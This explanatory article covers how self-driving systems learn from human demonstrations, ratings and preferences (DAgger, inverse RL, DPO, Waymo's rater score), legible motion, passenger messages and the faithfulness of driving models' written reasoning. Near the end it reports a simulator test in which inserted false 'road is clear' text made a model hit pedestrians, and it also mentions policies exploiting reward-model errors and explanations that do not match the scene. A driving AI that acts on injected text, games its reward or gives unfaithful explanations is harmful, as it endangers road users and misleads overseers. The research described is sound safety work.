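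Whether a driving network recovers from its mistakes can matter more than how often it makes them. If a network makes one bad decision every 100 seconds on average and recovers within a second, it spends about 1% of a 20-minute drive in situations its training didn't cover. If it never recovers, that share rises to about 92%. A common remedy is DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the network drives, an expert shows what it should have done in the situations it got into, and engineers add those examples to the training data.

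Imitation can also leave a car stuck. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a network to imitate a software expert in the CARLA simulator, and the car tended to remain stationary after stopping. They call this a common problem with imitation. It probably happens because a stationary car in a recording is nearly always still stationary a tenth of a second later, so a network that predicts no movement is usually right.

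They added a rule that presses the accelerator to 70% for one second if the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle ahead. The share of test routes that ran out of time fell from 29% to 14%, but the car committed more violations, and the share of routes it finished on time without a violation stayed at about 25%. The rule gets the car moving without helping it judge when it should go. Their network detected traffic lights but not their colour, so the rule could have pushed the car forward on red.

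### What average distance hides

Average distance can even favour a network that brakes for no reason. Suppose a driver holds a steady 10 metres per second for five seconds. One network drives at a steady 9.6, so it ends up 2 metres behind the driver and is 1 metre behind on average. Another brakes at 4 metres per second squared for half a second, then accelerates equally hard back to 10. It ends up 1 metre behind and is 0.9 metres behind on average. By this measure, the second network imitates the driver better, even though it jolts its passenger and flashes its brake lights at the driver behind.

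Measuring how far a plan is from what the human driver did also ignores the direction of the error. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives emergency braking as an example. A plan that stops two metres short of where the human driver stopped is usually safe, while one that stops two metres past that point may hit the car in front. The usual squared-error loss penalises both equally.

Engineers could add penalties for jerk and for overshooting, but then they are back to choosing weights by hand.

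### Inferring what drivers were aiming for

Inverse reinforcement learning, the method used to fit the courtesy weights to Californian lane changes, estimates the objective that best explains recorded driving. The car then maximises that objective instead of copying the recorded driving.

People don't always pick the best option, so the maximum-entropy version assumes only that they pick better trajectories more often:

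**P(τ) = e^score(τ) / Σ e^score(τ′)**

The sum is over every trajectory τ′ the driver could have taken. This probability distribution has the highest entropy of all those that match the average features of the recorded driving, which means that using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond those averages.

An example with two features shows how the weights come out. A driver waiting to turn left cares about her own delay, in seconds, and about how hard she makes an oncoming driver brake, in metres per second squared:

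**score = −a × delay − b × braking**

Suppose the recordings contain many examples of two situations.

| Situation | If she goes | If she waits | Drivers who go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | no delay, nobody brakes | 4 s delay | 88% |
| Tighter gap | no delay, oncoming driver brakes at 1 m/s² | 4 s delay | 27% |

Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds of going equals the difference between the two scores. For the wide gap, the odds are 88 to 12, whose logarithm is about 2, so 4a = 2 and a = 0.5. For the tighter gap, the logarithm is about −1, so 4a − b = −1 and b = 3. Because b is six times a, these drivers would accept about six seconds of delay to spare someone else 1 metre per second squared of braking.

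With dozens of features and millions of possible trajectories, software finds the weights by trial and error. It starts with a guess, calculates the average delay and braking those weights would produce, and compares them with the averages in the recordings. If drivers in the recordings make others brake less hard than predicted, the software raises b and tries again.

The weights apply to situations that aren't in the recordings. If waiting took ten seconds instead of four, the difference in scores would be 5 − 3 = 2, so the model predicts that 88% of drivers would take the tighter gap. As with a modular planner, an engineer can also read the weights and object to them.

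But the weights can be wrong if the list of features is incomplete. Suppose some of the drivers at the tighter gap waited because a cyclist was crossing, and the engineers hadn't included cyclists as a feature. The method would treat all the waiting as evidence of concern for the oncoming driver, so its estimate of b would be too high. The car would then be too cautious on streets without cyclists and would still give no weight to a cyclist in its path.

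The method also treats habits as preferences. If drivers in the recordings often roll through stop signs, the fitted objective gives little weight to stopping. Even perfect weights describe how people drive rather than how they want a car to drive them. Basu and colleagues conclude that people may be unable to demonstrate the style they want, so a car needs other kinds of guidance.

### Asking which trajectory is better

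Preference learning uses comparisons, which let people judge driving that they couldn't or wouldn't do themselves. Suppose a car is waiting to turn left and a van is eight seconds away. Seven people compare a cautious trajectory, in which the car lets the van pass first, with an assertive one, in which it turns at once. Five prefer the assertive trajectory.

The Bradley–Terry model turns such votes into scores. It gives each trajectory a reward r, and the probability that someone prefers the assertive one is:

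**P(assertive preferred) = e^r(assertive) / (e^r(assertive) + e^r(cautious))**

A vote of five to two means the rewards differ by the logarithm of 5/2, or about 0.92. This is the maximum-entropy formula with only two trajectories to choose from, but a judge, who might be a passenger or a pedestrian, makes the choice instead of the driver.

Engineers can fit a reward model to thousands of comparisons and then train the car to maximise it by reinforcement learning. The car may then exploit errors in the reward model, as it can with a hand-written score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the separate reward model and adjusts the driving policy itself. For each pair, it minimises:

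**loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))])**

Here π is the probability the policy assigns to a trajectory, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training began. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability, and β sets how close π must stay to π₀.

For the left turn, suppose the policy begins by strongly favouring caution.

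| Trajectory | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 30% | 50% |
| Cautious | 60% | 40% |
| All others | 10% | 10% |

Before training, both ratios are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. After training, with β = 1, the bracket is log(0.5/0.3) − log(0.4/0.6) = 0.51 + 0.41 = 0.92. The loss falls to 0.34 for the five people who preferred the assertive turn and rises to 1.25 for the two who didn't. The average over all seven is 0.60, the lowest possible value, so training stops. At this point σ(0.92) equals 5/7, the share of people who preferred the assertive turn.

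With only one judge, the loss keeps falling as the cautious trajectory's probability approaches zero, so the car could become far more certain than the people it learned from. A small β makes this easier. At β = 0.1, the policy would have to change the odds by a factor of about 9,500, instead of 2.5, to match the same five-to-two vote. Shang and colleagues use 0.1, but they add other terms to the loss that keep the policy near its earlier behaviour.

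Another, less obvious weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the odds between the two trajectories, so probabilities of 5% and 4% give the same loss as 50% and 40%. In the first case, the remaining 91% could go to trajectories that nobody has compared. This is a good reason to keep training the car to imitate sensible driving while it learns from comparisons.

### Waymo's rated trajectories

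Ordinary driving rarely requires much judgement, so comparisons are most useful in unusual situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Waymo dataset of 4,021 driving segments chosen to focus on unusual situations, such as a flock of birds on the road or a falling scooter. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, automatic filters selected 0.1% of the driving, and human reviewers kept about 30% of that.

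Trained raters find the moment in a segment when the car has to make a decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories, software picks out a varied set of usually fewer than 12, and the raters choose three, including at least one good one. Each trajectory starts with 10 points. It loses 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. Raters can deduct more if a trajectory has several faults.

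Under these deductions, a trajectory with one safety fault scores 8, the same as one that brakes needlessly and makes slow progress but endangers nobody. Both scores are above 6, the dataset's minimum for safe driving. Unless raters are stricter in practice than the published rules, a near miss can score as well as an overly cautious drive.

The rater feedback score measures how close a system's plan comes to a highly rated trajectory. It checks the car's position three and five seconds ahead. At 11 metres per second or more, the plan gets a trajectory's full rating if it is within 4 metres of it lengthwise and 1 metre sideways at three seconds, and within 7.2 and 1.8 metres at five seconds. The tolerances shrink at lower speeds, to half these values at walking pace. Outside them, the score falls quickly:

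**score = rating × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0)**

Here d is the larger of the lengthwise and sideways errors, each divided by its tolerance. Suppose raters gave 10 to a trajectory that passes a stopped truck at 11 metres per second, and a system plans to pass it more slowly. At three seconds, the plan is 6 metres behind the rated trajectory, which is 1.5 times the tolerance, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. At five seconds, it is 7 metres behind, which is just within the tolerance, so the score is 10. The average is 6.6. The full calculation compares the plan with all three rated trajectories and uses the best match at each time. Any final score below 4 is raised to 4.

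The rater score is a better measure than average distance because a plan can match any of several good trajectories. Xu and colleagues found only a mild correlation between the two measures across 19 competition entries. One entry had among the smallest distance errors but a lower rater score than most of the others.

The rater score can still miss needless braking because it measures only two moments of the drive. The network that jabbed its brakes in the earlier example was only 1 metre behind the human driver, well within the tolerance, so it would get full marks for matching a trajectory rated 10, even if the raters dislike unnecessary braking.

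Raters also judge each trajectory against recorded traffic, which can't react to the car. A merge may therefore look like a collision even if the other driver would have slowed down to allow it. This could make the ratings favour waiting too much wherever drivers have to negotiate.

Engineers have already used the rater score for training. Two competition entries, Poutine and AutoVLA, both ended their training with reinforcement learning. Poutine used the rater score as its reward and reached 7.986, while AutoVLA used a reward based on average distance and reached 7.556. Xu and colleagues attribute much of Poutine's larger gain from reinforcement learning to its reward, but the two systems also differed in their training data and written reasoning.

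Waymo isn't holding a formal competition in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) has the best published score on the hidden test set, 8.135. Its system uses a model that writes out its reasoning before planning a trajectory, and a controller that adjusts how strongly the reasoning influences the plan. The next best published score in its comparison is 8.079. In November 2026, *SWIFT* (2026) reported 8.005, and *NativeDrive* (2026) reported 7.86 without using reinforcement learning.

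In August 2025, the leading score was Poutine's 7.986, so the best published result has risen by about 0.15 in just over a year. Under the raters' rules, a system would gain roughly that much by avoiding one needless braking in every seven scenes. Seo and Joa also tested their controller in a driving simulator, where the car completed 262 of 300 scenes without leaving the road or causing a collision, compared with 252 for the original model. They ran each scene only once, so chance could account for some of the difference.

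### Does preference training add anything to imitation?

In *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) tested imitation and preference training separately and together on Waymo's dataset. They started with a model trained to predict traffic on a large set of Waymo's recordings. For each scene, it generated 12 trajectories for the car. A vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, received recent camera images, a top-down picture of each trajectory, and the car's speed and route. Step by step, it identified the important objects, what they might do and the risks, then chose the best trajectory. Pairing that trajectory with each of the other 11 gave 11 comparisons for DPO.

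They compared this with imitating the trajectory that human raters scored highest in each scene, and with DPO on pairs taken from the ratings. The last column gives the average distance over five seconds from the trajectory the raters scored highest.

| Training | Rater score | Distance error |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 7.29 | 3.19 m |
| Vision-language model's pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
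| Imitation only | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
| Imitation plus human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| Imitation plus vision-language model's pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Combining imitation with preference training worked best, and imitation alone did far better than preference training alone. On its own, preference training improved the rater score but moved the trajectories further from the raters' favourite. This may be partly because DPO's loss can fall while probability moves to trajectories outside the preference pair.

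But the imitation in this experiment already used human preferences, because the model copied the trajectory that raters liked best, which isn't necessarily what the driver did. The result therefore shows that a model learns more from a trajectory people rated highly than from comparisons made by another model, not that copying ordinary driving works better than asking people.

The vision-language model's pairs also led to a higher score than the human ones, but this doesn't show that it judges better, because it supplied 11 pairs per scene and the human ratings supplied three. A fairer test would use the same number of pairs from both sources. When Xu and colleagues checked the vision-language model's choices directly, they scored 7.30 on average, compared with 7.23 for the starting model's most likely trajectories. These scores also aren't comparable with the leaderboard's, because the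 driving model used Waymo's private training data and processed information about the road and traffic.

In one scene, a jaywalking pedestrian has nearly finished crossing. The starting model and the imitation-only model hold back, while the version with preference training moves on sooner, closer to the trajectory that the raters liked. Holding back resembles the delay that Autoware imposed on drivers behind it, but moving sooner resembles the prompt start that startled a pedestrian in San Francisco. Because nobody asked the pedestrian in this scene, the raters' preference can't show whether the earlier start avoids a delay like the first or startles someone like the second.

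### Rejecting driving that looks human but isn't safe

Yang and colleagues warn that training may achieve little if the pairs of trajectories people compare don't expose a trade-off. If one trajectory turns smoothly through a wide gap and the other hits a van, everyone will prefer the first, so their choices reveal little about how much weight to give delay, comfort and courtesy.

DriveDPO, a system built by Shang and colleagues, learns more from each preference pair by choosing the rejected trajectory carefully. Its policy picks from 8,192 fixed trajectories taken from human driving. In the first stage, the policy learns to prefer trajectories that are close to what the human driver did and score well on the NAVSIM benchmark, with much more weight on the benchmark. In the second stage, the software samples 1,024 trajectories from the policy and uses the best as the preferred one. For the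 rejected one, it uses the trajectory closest to the human driver's path among those with a NAVSIM score below 0.3.

The policy therefore learns to avoid driving that resembles a person's but leaves the road or causes a collision. After the first stage, it scored 88.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM. Training it to reject the worst available trajectory raised the score to 89.3, while training it to reject the unsafe trajectory closest to the human path raised it to 90.0. This result supports the advice to choose pairs that are hard to tell apart, although the gain is modest.

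The experiment also shows the problems with using only half of the first stage. A policy trained only to imitate scored 82.5, largely because it often left the drivable area. One trained only on the benchmark's rules scored 87.2. It made more progress than the imitation-only policy but did worse on collisions and on keeping a safe time to collision, and Shang and colleagues describe it as aggressive. Training a car to drive like people seems to restrain it in ways that the rules don't.

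DriveDPO used the NAVSIM benchmark to identify unsafe trajectories for its preference pairs, and no person compared any trajectories. NAVSIM was also the main test, so some of the improvement comes simply from training and testing on the same benchmark. Anything the benchmark omits is also missing from the pairs.

### Bad habits, or good manners?

A car that imitates people also learns their speeding, late braking and rolling stops. One response is to replace the driver's trajectory with a better one. According to *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026), 61.3% of scenes in the NAVSIM benchmark contain a trajectory that scores higher than the human driver's. The system in *DriveZero* (2026) learns without human demonstrations and beats the human driver's average of 94.8 on the same benchmark.

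These results are weaker evidence of bad human driving than they appear. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* examined 45,413 scenes in which the human driver scored below 95. In 45,253 of them, the driver lost weighted points only for making less progress than the benchmark's reference planner could have made safely, not for coming too close to anyone or braking too hard.

Some of the slow human drivers were probably daydreaming. Others may have been leaving room for a cyclist or letting someone merge, which NAVSIM's score doesn't reward. Replacing their driving with a faster trajectory could remove considerate behavior as well as hesitation. Before correcting a human example, engineers should check what the driver gained or gave up for someone else by going slowly, which the present score doesn't measure.

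Filtering is more convincing when a driving habit is clearly wrong. For example, engineers can remove recordings of cars running red lights without deciding how courteous a driver should be.

### Learning when people take over

Supervised cars provide another kind of comparison. When a driver takes over, it suggests that she preferred her own driving to the software's plan. TakeAD, the system that got stuck after stopping, learns from these comparisons.

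Liu and colleagues simulated takeovers because they had no public record of real ones. A rule-based planner with perfect knowledge of the simulated traffic monitored the car. It took over for two seconds if it predicted a collision or if its steering differed from the car's by more than a set amount. They first trained the network to imitate these interventions, as in DAgger, and then trained it on pairs that marked the planner's action as preferred and the network's as rejected.

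After one round, the share of successful routes rose from 25.4% to 29.8% with imitation alone, 33.2% with preference training alone, and 34.9% with both. After four rounds, it had reached 40.8%. The network also got better at merging, overtaking and giving way. As in VL-DPO, the combination worked best, but here preference training alone did better than imitation alone.

The planner took over only in response to danger or steering, never because the car had waited too long, so the pairs contained little about hesitation. Liu and colleagues report that the car still tended to get stuck at traffic lights afterwards and needed the rule that pressed the accelerator.

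Real drivers would supply some of the missing examples by pressing the accelerator when the car drives too slowly. They would also take over for reasons unrelated to bad driving, such as wanting to stop for coffee. In Ma and Zhang's simulator, drivers intervened repeatedly even though the car would never have crashed. If engineers treated every takeover as a correction, the car would learn to satisfy its most nervous drivers, so engineers would need to know why the driver took over. Drivers could give their reason afterward by pressing a button or saying it aloud.

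### A car that takes instructions

The same methods can fit one person's style. For *Drive My Way*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator and fill in a questionnaire about their background and habits. One network turned each questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another did the same for recordings of the person's driving. Training made the two lists more similar if they came from the same person and less similar if they didn't. The system can then estimate a new user's style from the questionnaire alone.

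Passengers can also give instructions such as "I'm late for work". During training, a language model converts each instruction into weights on safety, efficiency and comfort, along with a preferred speed and a minimum time to collision. Experts review these values, and the car then learns to drive by them through reinforcement learning.

The car scored 19% higher on efficiency with instructions the researchers label aggressive than with conservative ones, but its share of successful routes fell from 71.6% to 67.4%. The minimum time to collision varies with the instruction, so a passenger in a hurry gets a smaller safety margin, and so does everyone around the car. A fixed limit on risk would prevent this, but it would also make the driving styles differ less.

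In Wang and colleagues' user study, ten evaluators compared the car's driving with recordings of the person it was supposed to resemble. They rated the similarity from 1 to 10 for four drivers, two of whom had not been part of the training. The average ratings ranged from 7.8 to 8.7, compared with 3.5 to 6.2 for an earlier method. This is decent evidence that the car can reproduce a recognisable style. But the study measured resemblance rather than preference, and many people prefer a car that doesn't drive as they do.

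*STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the user a slider for how aggressively the car drives. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to learn how aggressive a trajectory is, but the comparisons come from rules rather than people. A trajectory counts as more aggressive if the car is faster, accelerates harder or gets closer to others. The user can choose a setting without demonstrating it. But a person who wants to turn promptly and keep well away from cyclists can't express that on a single scale.

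People can use words to distinguish such wishes. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) uses a language model to translate requests such as "I am feeling dizzy" into six weights for a conventional planner. The model describes the planned change in everyday language, and the change takes effect only after the user confirms it. This is a sensible check on misunderstandings, though the user sees only the description, not the weights.

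Raising one weight can lower the others, because the language model gives each weight a whole number up to 10 and the software divides that number by the average of all six. Suppose all six start at 5, and the language model raises the speed weight to 10 for a passenger in a hurry. The average rises to 5.83, so the other five weights fall by 14%, including the one on collision risk. Above a set level of risk, a separate, very large penalty that users can't change still applies. Below that level, a request for speed also makes the car somewhat less careful, unless the language model raises the collision weight to compensate.

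### Who does the judging?

Most of these systems learn from people watching a screen, or from software. Waymo's raters see camera images and a map with the trajectories drawn on it. They can recognise unnecessary braking but can't feel how hard it is, and comfort isn't one of their five criteria, so a car could satisfy the raters and still make its passengers queasy.

Asking passengers to rate the driving would help, and it is fairly practical. The 42 passengers in the Mercedes-Benz study gave roughly 2,500 ratings, more than the 1,437 rated trajectories in Waymo's public validation set (three for each of 479 segments). But passengers can't safely experience the rare emergencies in Waymo's data, so passenger ratings and ratings like Waymo's would have to cover different situations.

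A vision-language model can judge far more scenes than people can, but it may misread them. Seo and Joa cite research in which fewer than half of a driving model's written explanations matched the scene. In one of their own examples, a model's reasoning leads to a lane change that the road doesn't allow. The VL-DPO experiment offers the best response to this problem, using the model only to prepare training data and testing the result on held-out human ratings. This test can show that the model judges badly, but only on questions that the human raters considered.

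None of these studies reports asking pedestrians, cyclists or other drivers how the car treated them. Suppose the assertive left turn also passes close behind someone who has just stepped off the crosswalk. Five out of seven passengers prefer it, but only two out of seven pedestrians do. If equal numbers of passengers and pedestrians vote, the result is a tie and DPO leaves the policy unchanged. If ten times as many passengers as pedestrians vote, 68% of the votes favour the assertive turn, and the car learns to make it.

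The makeup of the panel therefore works like a weight in the driving objective, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Collecting more votes in the same proportions wouldn't change the result. Engineers could instead learn a separate score for each group and require the car to keep the pedestrian's score above a minimum before it considers the passenger's preference. They would still have to choose the minimum themselves.

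## Do signals and explanations make a car easier to predict?

A car with a well-chosen driving objective can still surprise people who can't tell what it is about to do. Everyone nearby can watch how the car moves, other road users can see its lights and any outside displays, and the people inside may also get information from a screen or voice messages.

### Motion that reveals the plan

In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (2014), Dragan and Srinivasa distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently work out the goal from the movement.

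They assume that people expect efficient movement. If C(ξ) is the cost of a trajectory ξ, such as its length or its changes of speed, then:

**predictability = e^(−C(ξ))**

The cheapest trajectory is the most predictable. To measure legibility, they estimate how likely each possible goal G looks to someone who has seen only the start of the movement:

**P(G | movement so far) ∝ P(G) × e^(−extra cost for G)**

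P(G) is how likely she thought G was before seeing the movement. The extra cost is the cost of reaching G with this start minus the lowest possible cost of reaching G. A movement that would be a detour on the way to G is therefore evidence against G. Legibility is the average probability she gives the true goal over the movement, with more weight on the early moments.

Suppose a car is 40 metres from a crosswalk, travelling at 10 metres per second, and plans to stop for a pedestrian. The predictable way to stop is to brake steadily at 1.25 metres per second squared, which takes 8 seconds. But after one second the car has lost only an eighth of its speed, so the pedestrian may not notice that it is braking.

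The car could instead brake at 2.5 for two seconds and then at 0.5 until it stops. After two seconds it has lost half its speed, so it is much clearer that the car is stopping.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the pedestrian at first thinks stopping and driving through are equally likely. After a second of steady braking, the extra cost is 0 for stopping and 0.5 for driving through, because a car that was going to drive through would have to speed up again. The formula gives a 62% probability that the car is stopping. After a second of early braking instead, the extra cost is 0.3 for stopping and 2 for driving through, and the probability is 85%. Early braking is therefore more legible, although it is less predictable because it isn't the lowest-cost way to stop.

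It also takes 12 seconds instead of 8, which may annoy the passenger and the driver behind. The car may recover some of that time, because a pedestrian who understands sooner can cross sooner, and the car might not have to stop.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction with 432 people online, using videos of a dot, a two-armed robot and a person, each reaching for one of two objects. Some movements went straight to the object, while others were exaggerated, swinging away from the wrong one. On a seven-point scale, people rated the direct movements an average of 0.8 points closer to what they had expected. But they identified the goal better from the exaggerated movements, which scored 6.75 on a measure that rewarded fast, correct guesses, compared with 5.73 for the direct movements and about 2.5 for random guessing.

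The direct movement was not more predictable for the two-armed robot. When the researchers asked five more people how they expected the robot to move, each gave a different answer. One thought its hand was too big to reach past the other object, and another thought it could move only one joint at a time. Cars have fewer ways of moving than robot arms, but people also disagree about what a car can do. The passengers in the driverless pods, for example, disagreed about whether a car needs to edge out at a junction.

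*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) reports that exaggerating a movement helped observers up to a point, beyond which the movement confused them and they grew less confident about the goal. Its remedy is to maximise legibility while keeping C(ξ) below a cap. A car that slowed to walking pace 100 metres before a crosswalk to signal that it was yielding would look as if it had broken down or was about to park.

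Exaggeration also works less well when there are more than two possible goals, because moving away from one can look like moving towards another. For example, if a car brakes early, a pedestrian can tell that it isn't driving through, but not whether it is yielding or about to turn into a side street just before the crosswalk.

### Lights, text and symbols

A turn signal lets people tell apart plans that begin with the same movement. It helps only if the car then does what it signalled, and one Waymo signalled left but went straight on.

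Cars can also use movement as a deliberate signal. Ryan Powell, Waymo's head of design and customer research, told NPR that a Waymo car might nudge forward at an intersection to show drivers and pedestrians that it is about ready to turn. But this looks the same as a car inching forward only to test whether someone will yield.

A new outside display could use a strip of light, a word or a symbol. A word can be specific, but people have to know the language and be able to read the word from a distance, perhaps in the rain. A coloured light is easier to see, but people have to learn what it means, and they can do that only if companies all use the same one.

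The content of a signal matters too. "Stopping" describes the car's own plan, whereas "Walk" is an instruction to the pedestrian. Following that instruction may be dangerous even if the car does stop, because a driver in the next lane may not. If two people are waiting on opposite sides of the road, neither can be sure the message is for them.

A display also has to handle changes in the car's plan. Updating it with every change could make it flicker between "stopping" and "going", but ignoring the changes could leave it out of date. The sensible solution is to treat the message as a commitment, so that once the car has shown that it is yielding, the planner must not switch to going first.

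Even a very reliable display isn't enough by itself. In the earlier game of chicken, the pedestrian should step out only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 100,000. A display that wrongly shows "stopping" once in every 10,000 encounters would be wrong ten times too often. But if she meets five such cars a day, she will see an error only about once every five and a half years, and by then she may have stopped checking whether the display is right.

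Braking is better evidence than a display because a slower car needs less distance to stop. With a half-second reaction and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, but only about 4 metres from 5 metres per second. A pedestrian who waits until the car has clearly slowed is therefore safer, even if its software then makes a mistake, than one who relies on a display that lights up while the car is still at full speed.

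A display is more useful once the car has stopped, because people can no longer watch it brake. A sign that the car was about to move could have helped the pedestrian in San Francisco who was surprised when a Waymo set off as soon as he had passed its front. A display could also show a driver waiting behind a stationary robotaxi whether it is yielding, dropping off a passenger or stuck.

### Messages for the people inside

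Passengers who feel the car brake may not know why. In *Why did my car just do that?* (2014), Koo, Kwac and colleagues tested what a voice message should contain. Sixty-four students drove a simulated car that braked by itself for obstacles and jaywalkers. About a second before the car braked, one group heard what it was doing ("Car is braking"), which the researchers called a "how" message. A second group heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both, and a fourth heard nothing.

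Drivers who heard only the "how" message, "Car is braking", ran over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both messages did so least often of the four groups, 1.06 times on average. Koo and colleagues suggest that the "how" message alone made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to the steering, which was still their job.

But drivers liked the safest message least. Hearing both the action and the reason made them anxious, perhaps because it was a lot to take in just before an emergency stop. They felt best without the "how" message and accepted the system more when they heard a reason.

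The driving result is suggestive rather than conclusive. The researchers recorded six measures of safe driving, including collisions and missed stop signs, and only the road-edge count differed significantly. The result also applies only to driver assistance, because a passenger in a driverless taxi isn't steering.

Later work supports giving short messages early. *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, a Stanford dissertation, describes four experiments, two of them on public roads with a visual display. Advance alerts made drivers less anxious and more alert, but too much information overwhelmed them. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan reports in DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* that explanations increased trust only if people heard them before the car acted.

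An early message such as "Braking" could help passengers predict what the car is about to do. A reason could also help them on later trips, if they learn from it that the car always slows for people near the kerb. Koo and colleagues measured feelings and driving, so their experiment can't show whether messages improved either kind of prediction. Dragan and Srinivasa's method would test this more directly. Researchers could show people a video with or without an explanation, stop it just before the car acts, and ask what the car will do next.

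### When the explanation is wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people videos of a simulated car dealing with hazards such as jaywalkers, erratic drivers and a flat tyre. Each person saw nine scenes three times, with the same lawful driving but a different explanation each time. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for instance, the correct explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." Another gave the wrong reason, a cyclist, and a third gave both the wrong reason and the wrong action, "Merging right."

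| Explanation | Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | Confidence in its driving (0–10) | Would rely on it rather than take control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4.6 | 5.2 | 36.5% |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.5 | 3.7 | 24.3% |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.7 | 2.8 | 16.0% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated identical driving so differently, but the ratings make sense if people treat the explanation as evidence of what the car has detected. A car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may wrongly predict a pedestrian's speed next time. People also lost more confidence when acting on the mistaken explanation would have caused a crash.

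Passengers would probably notice such errors less often than the viewers in the experiment did. The viewers saw the same scene with three explanations, which makes the wrong ones stand out, and they had nothing else to do. Every version also included an explanation, so the results show that a wrong explanation is worse than a correct one, but not that a correct one is better than none.

People are right to lose confidence if the explanation reflects what made the car brake, because the mistaken "cyclist" is then a sign that something went wrong. If a separate process produced the text, people can learn little about the driving from it, whether it is right or wrong.

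### Does the stated reason cause the driving?

This question has become practical because some new driving systems generate their own explanations. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images, writes a sentence or more about the scene and what to do, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk," and then produces a trajectory.

The text may cause the car to stop, or the model may have learned to produce both the text and the braking from the images. In the second case, the text and the braking would usually agree even though neither affects the other. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the action. An explanation can sound sensible, and even be true of the scene, without being faithful.

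*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) trained models with and without written reasoning and found that removing the reasoning barely changed their planning scores, while removing information about the car's own motion and route lowered them a lot. It proposes that the reasoning is a by-product of training. But because the test compares different models, it doesn't show whether a model that has learned to write reasons uses them to plan.

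A more direct test is to change only the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They deleted a model's reasoning, or rewrote its decision so that "nudge left" became "nudge right", and measured how far the trajectory moved. They subtracted the effect of a paraphrase that kept the meaning, since any change of wording can shift the output slightly. For scale, they compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

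The last column of the table shows how often, in the models' unedited output, the trajectory ended on the side the text had named.

| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of rewriting the decision | Went the way the text stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 7% | about 0% | too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

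AutoVLA's trajectory usually matches its text, but the content of the text has less effect than whether there is any text. This is likely because the model also receives a driving instruction, such as "turn left", which can determine both the text and the trajectory. Close agreement between an explanation and an action is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other.

NVIDIA's two Alpamayo models respond more to what the text means. Their scores for direction are no better than chance, partly because the measure uses the side on which the trajectory ends, without allowing for the shape of the road. A car that nudges left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up further to the right.

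*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), from Uber, found the same split between the models in the CARLA simulator. ORION's actions agreed with its text in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation, but the text didn't affect its plans through the reason a passenger would read. The researchers took a text that made ORION plan to go more slowly and shuffled the words into nonsense. The shuffled text moved the car's planned position after three seconds back by 0.43 metres, compared with 0.44 metres for the original. Repeating the single word "depicts" moved it back by 0.85 metres.

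Alpamayo 1.5 responded to the meaning of inserted text. On an empty road, text about a car ahead made it cover 20 metres less than usual in about six seconds. An instruction to accelerate moved its planned position slightly forward.

### A faithful explanation can be dangerous

If the text affects the driving, mistakes in the text can too. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly inserted false text stating that the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 then hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Without the inserted text, the model stopped every time.

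These results probably overstate the danger on real roads. NVIDIA trained the model on real footage, and CARLA's simulated graphics may have weakened its vision, making it rely more on the text. The researchers treat the measured effects as an upper limit. They also wrote the false text themselves, so the trials show what a bad explanation could do but don't measure how often the model produces one.

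Some evidence suggests that the reasoning text is useful on balance. Seo and Joa, whose controller adjusts how strongly the reasoning steers Alpamayo 1.5, also tested the car without the reasoning. It passed 243 of 300 simulated scenes, compared with 252 when it used the reasoning normally, and had 21 at-fault collisions instead of 13. With the controller, it had seven. They ran each scene once, so the difference in passes could be chance. But the pattern suggests that the reasoning should influence the car's plan without always determining it. In one scene the reasoning seemed correct, but following it fully still took the plan much too far ahead.

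### How often are the explanations right?

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's explanations and trajectories by hand. They counted an explanation as reliable if its claims matched the scene, the proposed manoeuvre was safe and the stated reason supported that manoeuvre. A third of the explanations failed, mostly because they described something that wasn't there. One described a vehicle in the next lane as directly ahead.

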